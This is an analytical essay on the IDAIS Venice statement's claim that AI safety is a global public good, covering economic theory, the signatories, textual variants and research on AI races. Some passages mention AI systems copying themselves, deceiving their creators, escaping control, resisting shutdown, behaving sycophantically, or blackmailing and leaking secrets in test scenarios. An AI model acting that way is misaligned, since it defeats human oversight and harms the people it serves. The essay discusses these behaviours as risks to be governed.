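# The IDAIS-Venice statement's claim that AI safety is a global public good

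## What the Venice statement says

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which senior scientists from China, Western countries and elsewhere discuss how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Each meeting ends with a joint statement. Four scientists convened the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, in October 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Meetings followed in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025). IDAIS says that the Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI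 labs.

The Venice meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). "AI safety" here means preventing catastrophe from loss of human control over advanced AI or from its malicious use. "Global public good" is an economics term with a fairly strict meaning. The signatories called AI safety a global public good to persuade states to work on it together, even while competing over AI.

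### The meeting and its signatories

The meeting ran from 5 to 8 September 2024 at the Casa dei Tre Oci, the Venice home of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The institute and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted the meeting, and the same four scientists convened it. The statement came out of the first day's sessions, which covered early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. The organisers released it on 16 September.

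IDAIS lists more than thirty signatories. Computer scientists come first, including a third Turing Award winner, Geoffrey Hinton, who took part remotely. Scholars of law and policy also signed, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Fu Ying, a former senior Chinese diplomat, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed as well. Two signatories worked for companies that build large models, Tang Jie at Zhipu AI in China and Sam Bowman at Anthropic in the United States. The signatories from Singapore included Ong Chen Hui, a serving official at the state's media and technology regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of its AI Safety Institute. Some of the Chinese research institutions on the list receive state funding and advise the government, according to a New York Times report that Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted.

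These signatures bound no government, though some of the signatories had access to governments. The text addresses states from the outside ("we call on states"). Its entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that researchers at Georgetown and Purdue built, is labeled "Enacted 2024-09-08", which could suggest otherwise. But Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, include "ethical and normative frameworks" among the instruments they want to track. The MIT AI Risk Repository has sorted AGORA's documents by legal force, with a separate "soft law" class for non-binding principles and declarations. "Enacted" here very likely means only that the group adopted its own text.

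The scientists had a chance to persuade policymakers and other experts, who joined them on the second day. They presented the statement to these guests directly and discussed how the international community might carry it out. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese-language account, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), names as guests Robinson, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee on AI. All three also signed the statement.

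It is hard to judge from the participants' own accounts how much such persuasion achieves. In FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says IDAIS statements have served as a reference for many governments' policies, including China's, but names no policy. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards and helped prepare several arms control treaties. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting and edits its magazine, *Noema*, so the comparison is best taken as a statement of what the hosts hoped for.

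### The central sentence

Economists call something a public good when it is both non-rival and non-excludable. Non-rival means that one party's use leaves no less for others. Non-excludable means that nobody can keep others from benefiting, including those who did not pay, which makes free-riding possible. A global public good has both properties on a world scale. The eradication of smallpox is a clear example. One person's freedom from the disease takes nothing from anyone else's, and the countries that paid for the campaign could not keep the result for themselves.

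The Venice statement does not mention either property or define "global public good" in any other way. The phrase occurs in the title and in one sentence of the opening paragraph, where the signatories write that "the global nature of these risks from AI makes it necessary to recognize ..." and to work towards global governance of the risks. The phrase does not appear again, and the proposals that fill most of the document never refer back to it.

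The only reason given is that the risks are global. This supports the second half of the sentence well, because if a system built in one country can do harm everywhere, that country's rules are everyone's concern. It gives weaker support to the first half, that AI safety is a global public good, because protection against a global threat can be an ordinary private good. A pandemic endangers everyone, yet a dose of vaccine that goes to one person cannot go to another, and the maker can refuse to sell it. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that whoever prevents an AI catastrophe prevents it for everybody at once. The signatories left this premise out, though many readers will accept it, at least for some kinds of catastrophe.

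The phrase had already appeared in the first IDAIS statement, which CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). That statement asserts that "AI safety is a global public good" and concludes, in the same sentence, that public and private investment should support it and that developers of safety advances should share them widely. An economist would recognise both conclusions, since they concern who pays for the good and who gets to use it. The Venice statement puts the phrase in its title but no longer draws these conclusions from it, although a separate proposal still calls for funding.

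The Chinese wording changed as well. The 2023 text had 全球的共同利益, "a common interest of the whole world", a diplomatic expression with no specific economic meaning. The official translation of the Venice statement has 全球公共产品. 公共产品, literally "public product", is a standard Chinese term for what economists call a public good, so the later wording is more exact. It is also less prominent, because the Chinese title is simply "IDAIS Venice Consensus" and the term occurs only in the central sentence. That sentence uses the verb 视为, "regard as", where the English has "recognize". Recognising AI safety as a public good means acknowledging something that is already so, while regarding it as one is closer to deciding how to treat it.

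The word for safety also differs. Chinese 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety", meaning freedom from accidents, and "security", meaning protection against enemies and attackers. The same Tsinghua page uses 安全 in the second sense, in the name of the international security centre that Fu Ying directs there. A Chinese reader can therefore take 人工智能安全 as AI safety, AI security or both. The ambiguity does limited harm in this statement, because the signatories worry about both loss of control, which is a safety problem, and malicious use, which is largely a security problem. It matters more when officials adopt the phrase, because states do not usually think of their security as something to supply to their rivals.

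Some early readers writing in English dropped the word "safety". In *AI could soon be beyond our control*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) told *Fortune* readers that governments should think of AI itself as a global public good, and Gardels writes of regulating "AI as a global public good". That is a different claim, and the natural policy to follow from it is to spread the technology. The Venice signatories wanted states to share the work of preventing disasters, which they distinguished from competition over AI capabilities.

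### Emergency preparedness

The Venice statement makes three proposals. First, national AI safety authorities should agree on emergency preparations, coordinated by an international body. Second, before deploying a model whose capabilities pass a set threshold, developers should have to make a high-confidence case that it is safe and should show that it will not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing meeting. Third, global funds should pay for independent research on AI safety and on verification, the methods a state can use to check safety claims made by a developer or another state.

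The emergency proposal begins inside each country. States would first set up authorities able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within their own borders. Those authorities would then meet and commit themselves to a short list of measures:

- Registration and disclosure, so that each authority knows which models exist in its jurisdiction and something about them.
- Incident reporting.
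- Tripwires. The English text leaves the word unexplained, but the Chinese translation has 预警触发点, "early-warning trigger points". A tripwire is thus a sign, fixed in advance, that sets off a response. The New York Times report gives two examples of such signs: a system that can copy itself, and one that intentionally deceives its creators.
- Contingency plans, including a global plan for severe incidents.

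Together, the parts would work roughly as follows. A developer registers a new model with its national authority. Testing shows that the model can copy itself to other computers, which is one of the agreed tripwires. The authority reports this to its counterparts abroad, and they all follow a plan they drew up beforehand. Hadfield described the current lack of any such arrangement to the New York Times, asking "who are you going to call?" if researchers detect models "starting to autonomously self-improve".

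The signatories report that experts expect advanced AI in the coming decades and that many expect it imminently. They want these emergency preparations in either case, which makes the proposal easier to accept for governments that doubt the shorter forecasts.

At first, the international body would bring the national authorities together, help them develop and audit safety regulations, and ensure that states adopt a minimal set of measures. Over time it could also set standards for verification and use them to enforce safety rules in each country. For enforcement the signatories suggest incentives and penalties, "such as conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". A country that did nothing to avert a catastrophe would still benefit if others averted it, but those others could deny it access to their markets. Penalties of this kind are therefore one answer to free-riding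 on a public good, although the signatories do not make this connection themselves.

The Venice statement also calls the body only an initial mechanism. Its longer-term proposal is an international regime that would prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, which is a far larger demand than registration and reporting.

The signatories do not specify which models developers would have to register, what would count as a severe incident, which states would belong to the body or who would pay for it. The 2023 statement was more specific about registration, recommending a mandatory register for models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives.

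### The research funds, and two versions of the text

The third proposal is for states, philanthropists, corporations and experts to set up a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. The money would go to foundational research on how to make advanced systems safe and to verification methods that protect privacy and secrets. These methods would let a state check a developer's test results, and perhaps one day another state's declarations about its large training runs, without seeing everything else.

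The signatories argue that safety research should take place around the world, with money from many governments and philanthropists, so that no single developer or state controls the findings. They do not argue here that private firms tend to underfund a good that everyone enjoys and nobody can charge for, which is the usual public-good argument. Corporations fit a little awkwardly into the case for independence. The detailed proposal includes them among the supporters of the funds, but the summary near the top of the statement mentions only governments and philanthropists.

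Copies of the statement differ on how large the funds should become. *Noema* printed the three recommendations "in full", according to Gardels, but its wording differs from the AGORA copy in at least three places.

| Passage | *Noema* | AGORA |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the research funds | "a third of AI research and development" | "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures" |
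| What a developer's safety case should be | a demonstration that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner" | "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe |
| The international body's work on safety regulations | "development and eventual auditing" | "development and auditing" |

Tsinghua AIR printed both the English text and the official Chinese translation, and its English matches AGORA's in all three places. In the Chinese, the funds reach 重要比例 ("an important proportion"), again without a figure. The figure of a third appeared earlier in the series, in 2023, when participants asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. The request to developers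 concerned their own budgets, whereas *Noema*'s version sets a target for independent funds. Neither *Noema* nor AGORA explains the discrepancy.

Anyone can check a one-third target against what governments and companies actually spend, but almost any government could claim to have met a target of "a significant fraction." The vaguer wording may make the statement easier to sign. It is also safer to quote as the group's position, because two copies use it and one of them appears beside the official translation.

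The two descriptions of a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, set different requirements. AGORA's wording requires numbers and makes the scientific community the judge. *Noema*'s wording emphasizes a low probability of harm and reasoning that outsiders can follow. A developer could satisfy *Noema*'s version with a clear qualitative argument that would fail AGORA's. Neither version gives a figure for how low the probability of harm would have to be.

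## The theory of public goods and how it reached AI safety

The Venice signatories called AI safety a "global public good", a term from economics. The central result of public goods theory is that people who decide separately will supply too little of a public good, even when all of them want it. The size of the shortfall and the ways to reduce it depend on details that the term doesn't specify.

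### Four types of good

Paul Samuelson gave the theory its mathematical form in a three-page article, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). He contrasted ordinary private goods with collective consumption goods, where one person's use "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). This definition includes only non-rivalry. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Samuelson's friend Richard Musgrave with the two-property definition, which adds non-excludability. Combining the two properties gives four types of good, which Musgrave and his wife Peggy first set out as a table in 1973.

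| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate |

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give all of these examples but the bread.

A good can be public even if no government supplies it. Its status can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts used to be a public good because it was hard to stop anyone from tuning in, but digital technology has made exclusion easy. A patent likewise restricts the use of an idea that anyone could otherwise use. Pure cases are also rarer than the table suggests. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* recounts the economist Stephen Enke's objection in 1955 that roads, hospitals and even air defence get worse for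 each user as others make claims on them. Samuelson conceded the point and called his model an extreme case, useful for analysing the many mixtures in between.

A later definition, in the P2P Foundation's *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods*, goes further and counts a good as public if it is "de facto public in consumption". By this definition, governments can make something a public good by opening it to everyone. This is close to the Chinese text of the Venice statement, in which states are to "regard" AI safety as a public good.

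### Why too little gets supplied

Suppose that two states can each make a safety effort that costs 4 and brings a benefit worth 3 to each of them. A private good is worth producing if its buyer values it at more than it costs. Samuelson's test for a public good compares the cost with the sum of everyone's valuations, because everyone uses the same unit. Each effort passes this test, since 3 plus 3 is more than 4. But if each state counts only its own benefit, neither makes the effort, because it would spend 4 to gain 3, and both end with nothing. If both made the effort, each would receive benefits worth 6 at a cost of 4, a net gain of 2.

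Prices do not solve this problem. In Hammond's account of Samuelson's argument, nobody can work out how much of a public good to provide without knowing how much each person values it, and each person gains by understating that value and leaving others to pay. The same incentive undermines voluntary contributions. Samuelson imagined training people to report their valuations honestly but did not expect them to obey, and he offered no workable alternative.

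Free-riding is benefiting from what others supply without contributing. Musgrave described it as early as 1939, in a footnote. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, some earlier writers treated people who behaved this way as a "pathological group", and Musgrave assumed only for the sake of argument that everyone belonged to it. He thought real political behaviour mixed selfish and unselfish motives. Experiments have partly supported his view. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, start from the observation that people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts.

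Within a country, governments usually fund public goods through taxation. Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern extended the theory to the international level in *Global Public Goods* (1999), a United Nations Development Programme volume. They called a public good global if its benefits reach across groups of countries, populations and generations. They also distinguished final goods, such as peace, from intermediate ones, such as the treaties and international bodies that help to produce it. No authority can tax states as a state taxes its citizens, so a global public good depends on states choosing to pay for it.

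Sometimes one member of a group will contribute regardless of what the others do. Mancur Olson, who extended the free-riding argument to all kinds of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough from a good to supply it alone. If one state in the example is larger and each effort is worth 5 to it, it gains 1 by making its own effort, whatever the other does, and the smaller state receives a benefit of 3 for free. The supply is still too low because the smaller state makes no effort. Its effort would bring a total benefit of 8 at a cost of 4, but it would receive only 3 of that benefit.

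A small subgroup may also come out ahead even if it pays the whole cost, but its members then face the same problem among themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out. This may apply to advanced AI, which a few states dominate. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could supply safety to the world while pursuing their own interests, for example by enforcing standards that suit them. They add that if each power acts alone, competition between them could undo part of the benefit.

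### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

So far the level of the good has been the sum of the two states' efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed this and that many goods work differently. The level of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution anyone makes, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. The level of a best-shot good equals the largest single contribution, as when many people search for one prize that would benefit them all.

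The table shows how much this changes the outcomes for states A and B in the original example. A state still loses 4 by making the effort, and each state still gains 6 when the good is fully supplied.

| | Both make the effort | Only A makes it | Neither makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | A 2, B 2 | A −1, B 3 | A 0, B 0 |
| Weakest link | A 2, B 2 | A −4, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Best shot | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 6 | A 0, B 0 |

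When a public good depends on the sum of two states' efforts, each state does better by holding back, whatever it expects the other to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to contribute means little without a penalty for breaking it.

In the weakest-link case, a state gains nothing by free-riding. If it holds back, it ends with 0 instead of 2, because its own failure sets the level for both. Doubt about the other state could still stop it from contributing, since it loses 4 if it contributes alone. On these numbers, it can expect to gain from contributing only if the chance that the other will do so is above two thirds. Good evidence of what the other state is doing could therefore be enough by itself to persuade it to contribute. If one state is too poor to make the effort, the other could give it nearly 2 in aid and still come out ahead.

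With a best-shot good, one effort is enough and a second is wasted. Each state would act if it were sure that the other would not, but would rather wait and collect 6 while the other acts. If neither knows the other's plans, both may wait. In the only equilibrium where both states follow the same strategy, each acts with a probability of one third, so neither acts in four cases out of nine.

Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with the standard case, undersupply is much milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Raising the cost in the example to 7 shows part of the reason. A single best-shot effort would still be well worth making for the pair, who gain 12 between them, but neither state would bear a cost of 7 for its own benefit of 6. This cannot happen to the two states with a weakest-link good, because an effort that isn't worthwhile for each of them isn't worthwhile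 for the pair either. Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute in turn in the laboratory and found the predicted differences, with the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link case to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community may survive only if everyone does their duty. This gives some reason to hope that states will cooperate against catastrophe, but only where each state's failure would endanger all of them and they know it.

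Most real goods probably lie between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) places "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in this middle range. For a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, but the others still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) indicates that suitable institutions can raise cooperation on both kinds, and that some arrangements for weaker-link goods hold without an outside power to punish defectors.

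Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies these distinctions to global problems. One capable state could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. Climate change depends on total emissions. Barrett adds goods that require states to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and goods that require them only to agree on a common standard.

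A government that knows only that AI safety is a public good does not yet know what kind of cooperation it needs, because that depends on the type of public good. If two states' efforts add up, they need a way to share costs and to penalise the one that stops paying. If the good is weakest-link, inspections would help them a great deal. If it is best-shot, inspections would help little, and the states would have to settle who acts and whether the other will help to pay.

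### The idea in AI research before Venice

Writers on catastrophic risk took up the economic argument well before the Venice meeting. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described reducing existential risk as a global public good. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Free-riding is a particular danger because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot contribute. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in general, and AI was only one source of it.

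Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied the theory of collective action to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and that responsible development may therefore require solving a collective action problem. They also argued that cooperation is easier when companies trust one another and when a company loses little if others fail to match its caution. That loss is the −1 or the −4 in the table above. Hadfield later signed the Venice statement, which is addressed to states rather than companies.

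Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) focus on states in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Hadfield was again a co-author, as was Yoshua Bengio, one of the Venice conveners. Ho and colleagues argue that advanced AI may create global negative externalities, meaning harms to people with no part in developing or using it. They also expect the geopolitical rewards of rapid development to discourage states from regulating AI adequately on their own. They propose, among other things, an AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to give safety research more money, computing power and coordination.

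Externalities are a broader category than public goods. Public goods produce external benefits, but many external benefits come from rival or excludable goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. One can therefore accept what Ho and colleagues say about global harms without agreeing that AI safety is a public good.

### Shanghai, July 2024

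*AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a Chinese report by Wang, Jia, Zhao and colleagues, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai two months before Venice. Its title is nearly the same as the Venice statement's. Blomquist and colleagues, who seem to include two of the same people, say the report covers AI governance broadly, including reliability and fairness as well as safety. The public goods in it are mainly shared knowledge and the capacity to govern AI, so that one country can learn from another's policies. The Venice signatories used the phrase more narrowly.

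The term had other uses at the same conference. Concordia AI (2024), a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, held a forum on the safety of advanced AI. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told the forum that independent testers provide a public good because they reduce the industry's safety costs. The conference's official text, the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), appeals to "global cooperation and a collective effort".

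Chinese diplomacy uses the phrase in its own way. Huanqiu's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), a news article on the conference whose title means "China contributes wisdom to global AI governance", presents China as a responsible AI power that is working to provide the international community with more 公共产品, "public goods". It then discusses China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and a United Nations resolution China had proposed, so the goods seem to be initiatives and forums that China offers to the world. This use of the phrase does not involve free-riding. A year later Premier Li Qiang presented AI itself as an international public good, according to TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025). This usage may have made the Venice title more acceptable in Beijing, but a government can use the phrase this way without accepting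 that states tend to neglect AI safety.

The only clear source of the Venice title is the first IDAIS statement, which used the phrase in October 2023, nine months before the Shanghai report came out. The report could at most have affected the Chinese translation, and a translator would not have needed it to find the standard economic term.

Some participants at Venice knew the research, since Hadfield had co-written two of the papers and Bengio one. Some of the statement's practical proposals closely resemble participants' earlier work and remarks. Ho and colleagues suggested that states might restrict imports of AI from countries without international certification, and the Venice statement would similarly make market access depend on compliance. Concordia AI reports that Bengio called for risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms at the Shanghai forum, and both ideas appear in the statement.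 This is reasonable evidence that the participants brought these proposals with them. Bostrom and others had also made the public-good argument before the Venice meeting, but no direct evidence connects their work to the sentence that the signatories adopted.

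## Whether AI safety fits the definition

The Venice signatories left out some premises of their argument. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm people everywhere.
2. Whoever prevents one therefore protects everybody. Nobody can exclude others from the protection, and one country's protection takes nothing from another's.
3. States and companies that act alone will therefore do too little.
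4. They therefore need to cooperate.

How well this works depends on what "AI safety" refers to, and people use the phrase for several different things.

### Four things the good could be

| Candidate | Rival? | Excludable? | Closest supply type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world at low risk from AI | No | No | Weaker-link: every developer adds some risk, and the most careless may add most of it |
| Safety knowledge | No | Yes, until someone publishes it | Best-shot: one discovery can serve everyone |
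| Tools for checking AI systems | Software no, auditors' time yes | Yes | Best-shot to invent, weakest-link to use |
| Institutions | Rules no, staff time yes | Partly, through membership | Sum of many efforts |

Only a world at low risk from AI is both non-rival and non-excludable, as a public good must be. A country that spends nothing on AI safety still benefits when other countries' spending lowers the risk. Safety knowledge is non-rival, but a company can keep a technique secret or patent it, which makes it a club good while the secret or patent lasts. Blomquist and colleagues, whose March 2025 paper is the main analysis of the subject, expect most such knowledge to spread eventually because AI researchers have usually posted their work openly, but that practice could change.

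Anyone can copy testing software without leaving less of it for others, but an auditor who spends a month at one company can't spend that month at another. One team could invent a verification method for the whole world, but it would fail in any state that refused to let inspectors use it. An international body can refuse to admit members, though its rules may also lower the risk for outsiders. In that case, the public good is the lower risk rather than the body itself.

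Blomquist and colleagues take the signatories of the Venice statement to mean that safety protocols and verification mechanisms are the public good, comparable to clean air. The statement partly supports this reading, since it once describes AI safety as an "area of academic and technical activity", and such activity produces protocols. But its central sentence calls AI safety a global public good because the risks are global, which suggests that the good is the absence of those risks. IDAIS also calls verification methods "enablers for domestic governance and international cooperation", which makes them a means to something else. Blomquist and colleagues themselves separate core goods from the tools for supplying them, and under technical safety they list "safe and controllable AI systems" as the core good, which seems closer to what the signatories meant.

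### AI itself as a public good

The claim that AI safety is a global public good differs from the claim that AI itself is one, or ought to become one. Twenty-one researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration at the United Nations in September 2024, the same month as the Venice meeting. They wanted to foster AI as a "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Venice conveners, co-sponsored the declaration, so he has supported both claims.

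AI today is not a global public good. Companies charge for access to their best models, and a chip that is answering one user's request is not free to answer another's. Governments exclude people too, and Blomquist and colleagues point to the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, seems to agree that AI is not yet a global public good. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, quotes him as wanting to "start transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good".

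In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) warns of destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Because these risks are global, Bengio concludes that societies should manage transformative AI as a global public good. The Venice statement starts from the same premise but concludes that AI safety, rather than AI itself, is the public good. Bengio's inference is weaker. If a technology endangers everyone, that is a reason to control it together, but control may well mean keeping some people from having it. Wide access would worsen the chaos caused by weak actors. Joint management of AI may still be wise, but it doesn't follow from the economics of public goods.

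### Whether prevention protects everyone

Loss of control supports the first two premises most strongly. If an AI system escaped its developers and could resist every attempt to shut it down, no country, however rich, could avoid the consequences, and anyone who had prevented the escape would have protected everyone.

Preventing malicious use fits the definition less clearly. An attacker who uses AI to break into power grids has to choose targets, and securing one country's grid does not secure its neighbour's, so such defences are national goods. A developer could even try to train a model to refuse to help with attacks on the developer's own country but help with attacks on others. An engineered pandemic, however, could spread from wherever it began. The premises therefore hold for loss of control and some kinds of misuse, but the statement's definition of AI safety is broader.

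The harm from many technological accidents has also been confined to one country. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) write in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, when the US military was changing its aircraft very quickly. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or regional rules, often after a local accident such as the one at Three Mile Island. They suggest that AI safety could develop the same way, with international systems built from national ones.

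This works well for faults that appear on a small scale first, but poorly for a danger whose first serious instance could be global. Blomquist and colleagues accept that advanced AI may pose such dangers and that safety measures are likely to be much harder to add after deployment.

### Whether states and companies do too little

A company that builds advanced AI would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, so it has some reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how strong this incentive is. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The lab that finishes first has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Each lab takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the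 other two thirds fall on its rivals.

The three labs race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. This period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If one rule held all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures depend on them. These numbers are not forecasts, but the gap is still striking because the rule is chosen only for the labs' benefit.

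Free-riding explains only part of the gap, and the rest comes from the contest for the prize, which would push labs to hurry even if each of them bore the whole danger. Gan removes the two causes one after the other, in both orders, and averages the results. By this measure, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. An argument based only on what kind of good AI safety is will therefore understate how much competitors undersupply it.

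*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that human players chose unsafe development under competitive pressure, even when the risk harmed their own interests. Their general appetite for risk explained little of their behaviour. Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect in theory, but only if losing is very damaging and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with inferior technology. A laggard with no hope of winning gives up, which is safer for everyone.

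### Whether capability brings safety with it

A more hopeful objection is that safety may be a by-product of capability. If better models are also safer, companies will supply safety by pursuing profit. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the factor that best explained the differences between models, accounting for about 71 percent of the variation. They then correlated the models' scores on this factor with their results on a range of safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable model was always the safer one.

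For several well-known tests the correlation was high:

- 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms.
- 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- 0.78 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers also used to study human oversight of AI.

Three tests of social bias had correlations with capability between −0.37 and 0.33. The correlation was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games, and −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. More capable models tended to score better on moral knowledge but worse on these two measures. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

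Later studies have mostly found a weak link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety score. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more general knowledge completed more tasks but were more inclined to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios.

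These results need some caution because safety benchmarks often disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability rank models in a similar order, while tests with the same safety label often don't. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some safety properties improve as models grow, some worsen, and many hardly change. Some kinds of safety may therefore improve as models become more capable, but a government can't count on the others to do so.

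Blomquist and colleagues worry that work on safety can also make AI more capable, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better methods for seeing how a model works inside could help its overseers, but they could also help a rival build a stronger one. A state that fears its competitor's AI more than it fears accidents will hesitate to share these methods. A world at low risk from AI is still non-rival and non-excludable, but some of the knowledge needed to reach it becomes a competitive asset that its owners have a reason to withhold.

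The paradox affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Blomquist and colleagues say states could share incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful output without revealing much. They consider alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, hard to separate from capability.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Sharing safety knowledge could also fail because people tend to take more risk once an activity becomes safer. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the March 2025 paper, has worked with several colleagues on models of this tendency, called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as familiar cases, in which bolder behaviour cancels some but not all of the benefit. In an AI race, competition can lead developers to take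 enough extra risk to cancel the benefit entirely.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example in which a leading state and a lagging one each decide, period by period, whether to deploy the most powerful version of a technology they can build, deploy a weaker version they understand better, or wait and learn more. Losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. In the first scenario, every full-power deployment carries a 21 percent risk of disaster. Both states can then wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. On the paper's assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 percent.

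If safety research cuts the risk of disaster from a full-power deployment to 16 percent, both states find the risk low enough to deploy at full power, whether they are ahead, behind or level. The chance that the race ends in disaster then rises to about 17 percent. Researchers would have to cut the risk per deployment to about 5 percent to make the world nearly as safe as it was when the higher risk made both states cautious.

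The possibility that safety research increases net risk does not justify keeping findings secret. Modeling Cooperation, discussing a closely related model by Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, says that such an increase is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it needs quite restrictive assumptions. The more realistic worry is that competition erodes some or all of the benefit. Developers who already push performance as far as they can have little room to take more risk when safety improves, so for them better safety does reduce risk. Stafford and colleagues add that safety improvements are more likely to help when rivals are bitter enemies, since such rivals would deploy dangerous technology anyway.

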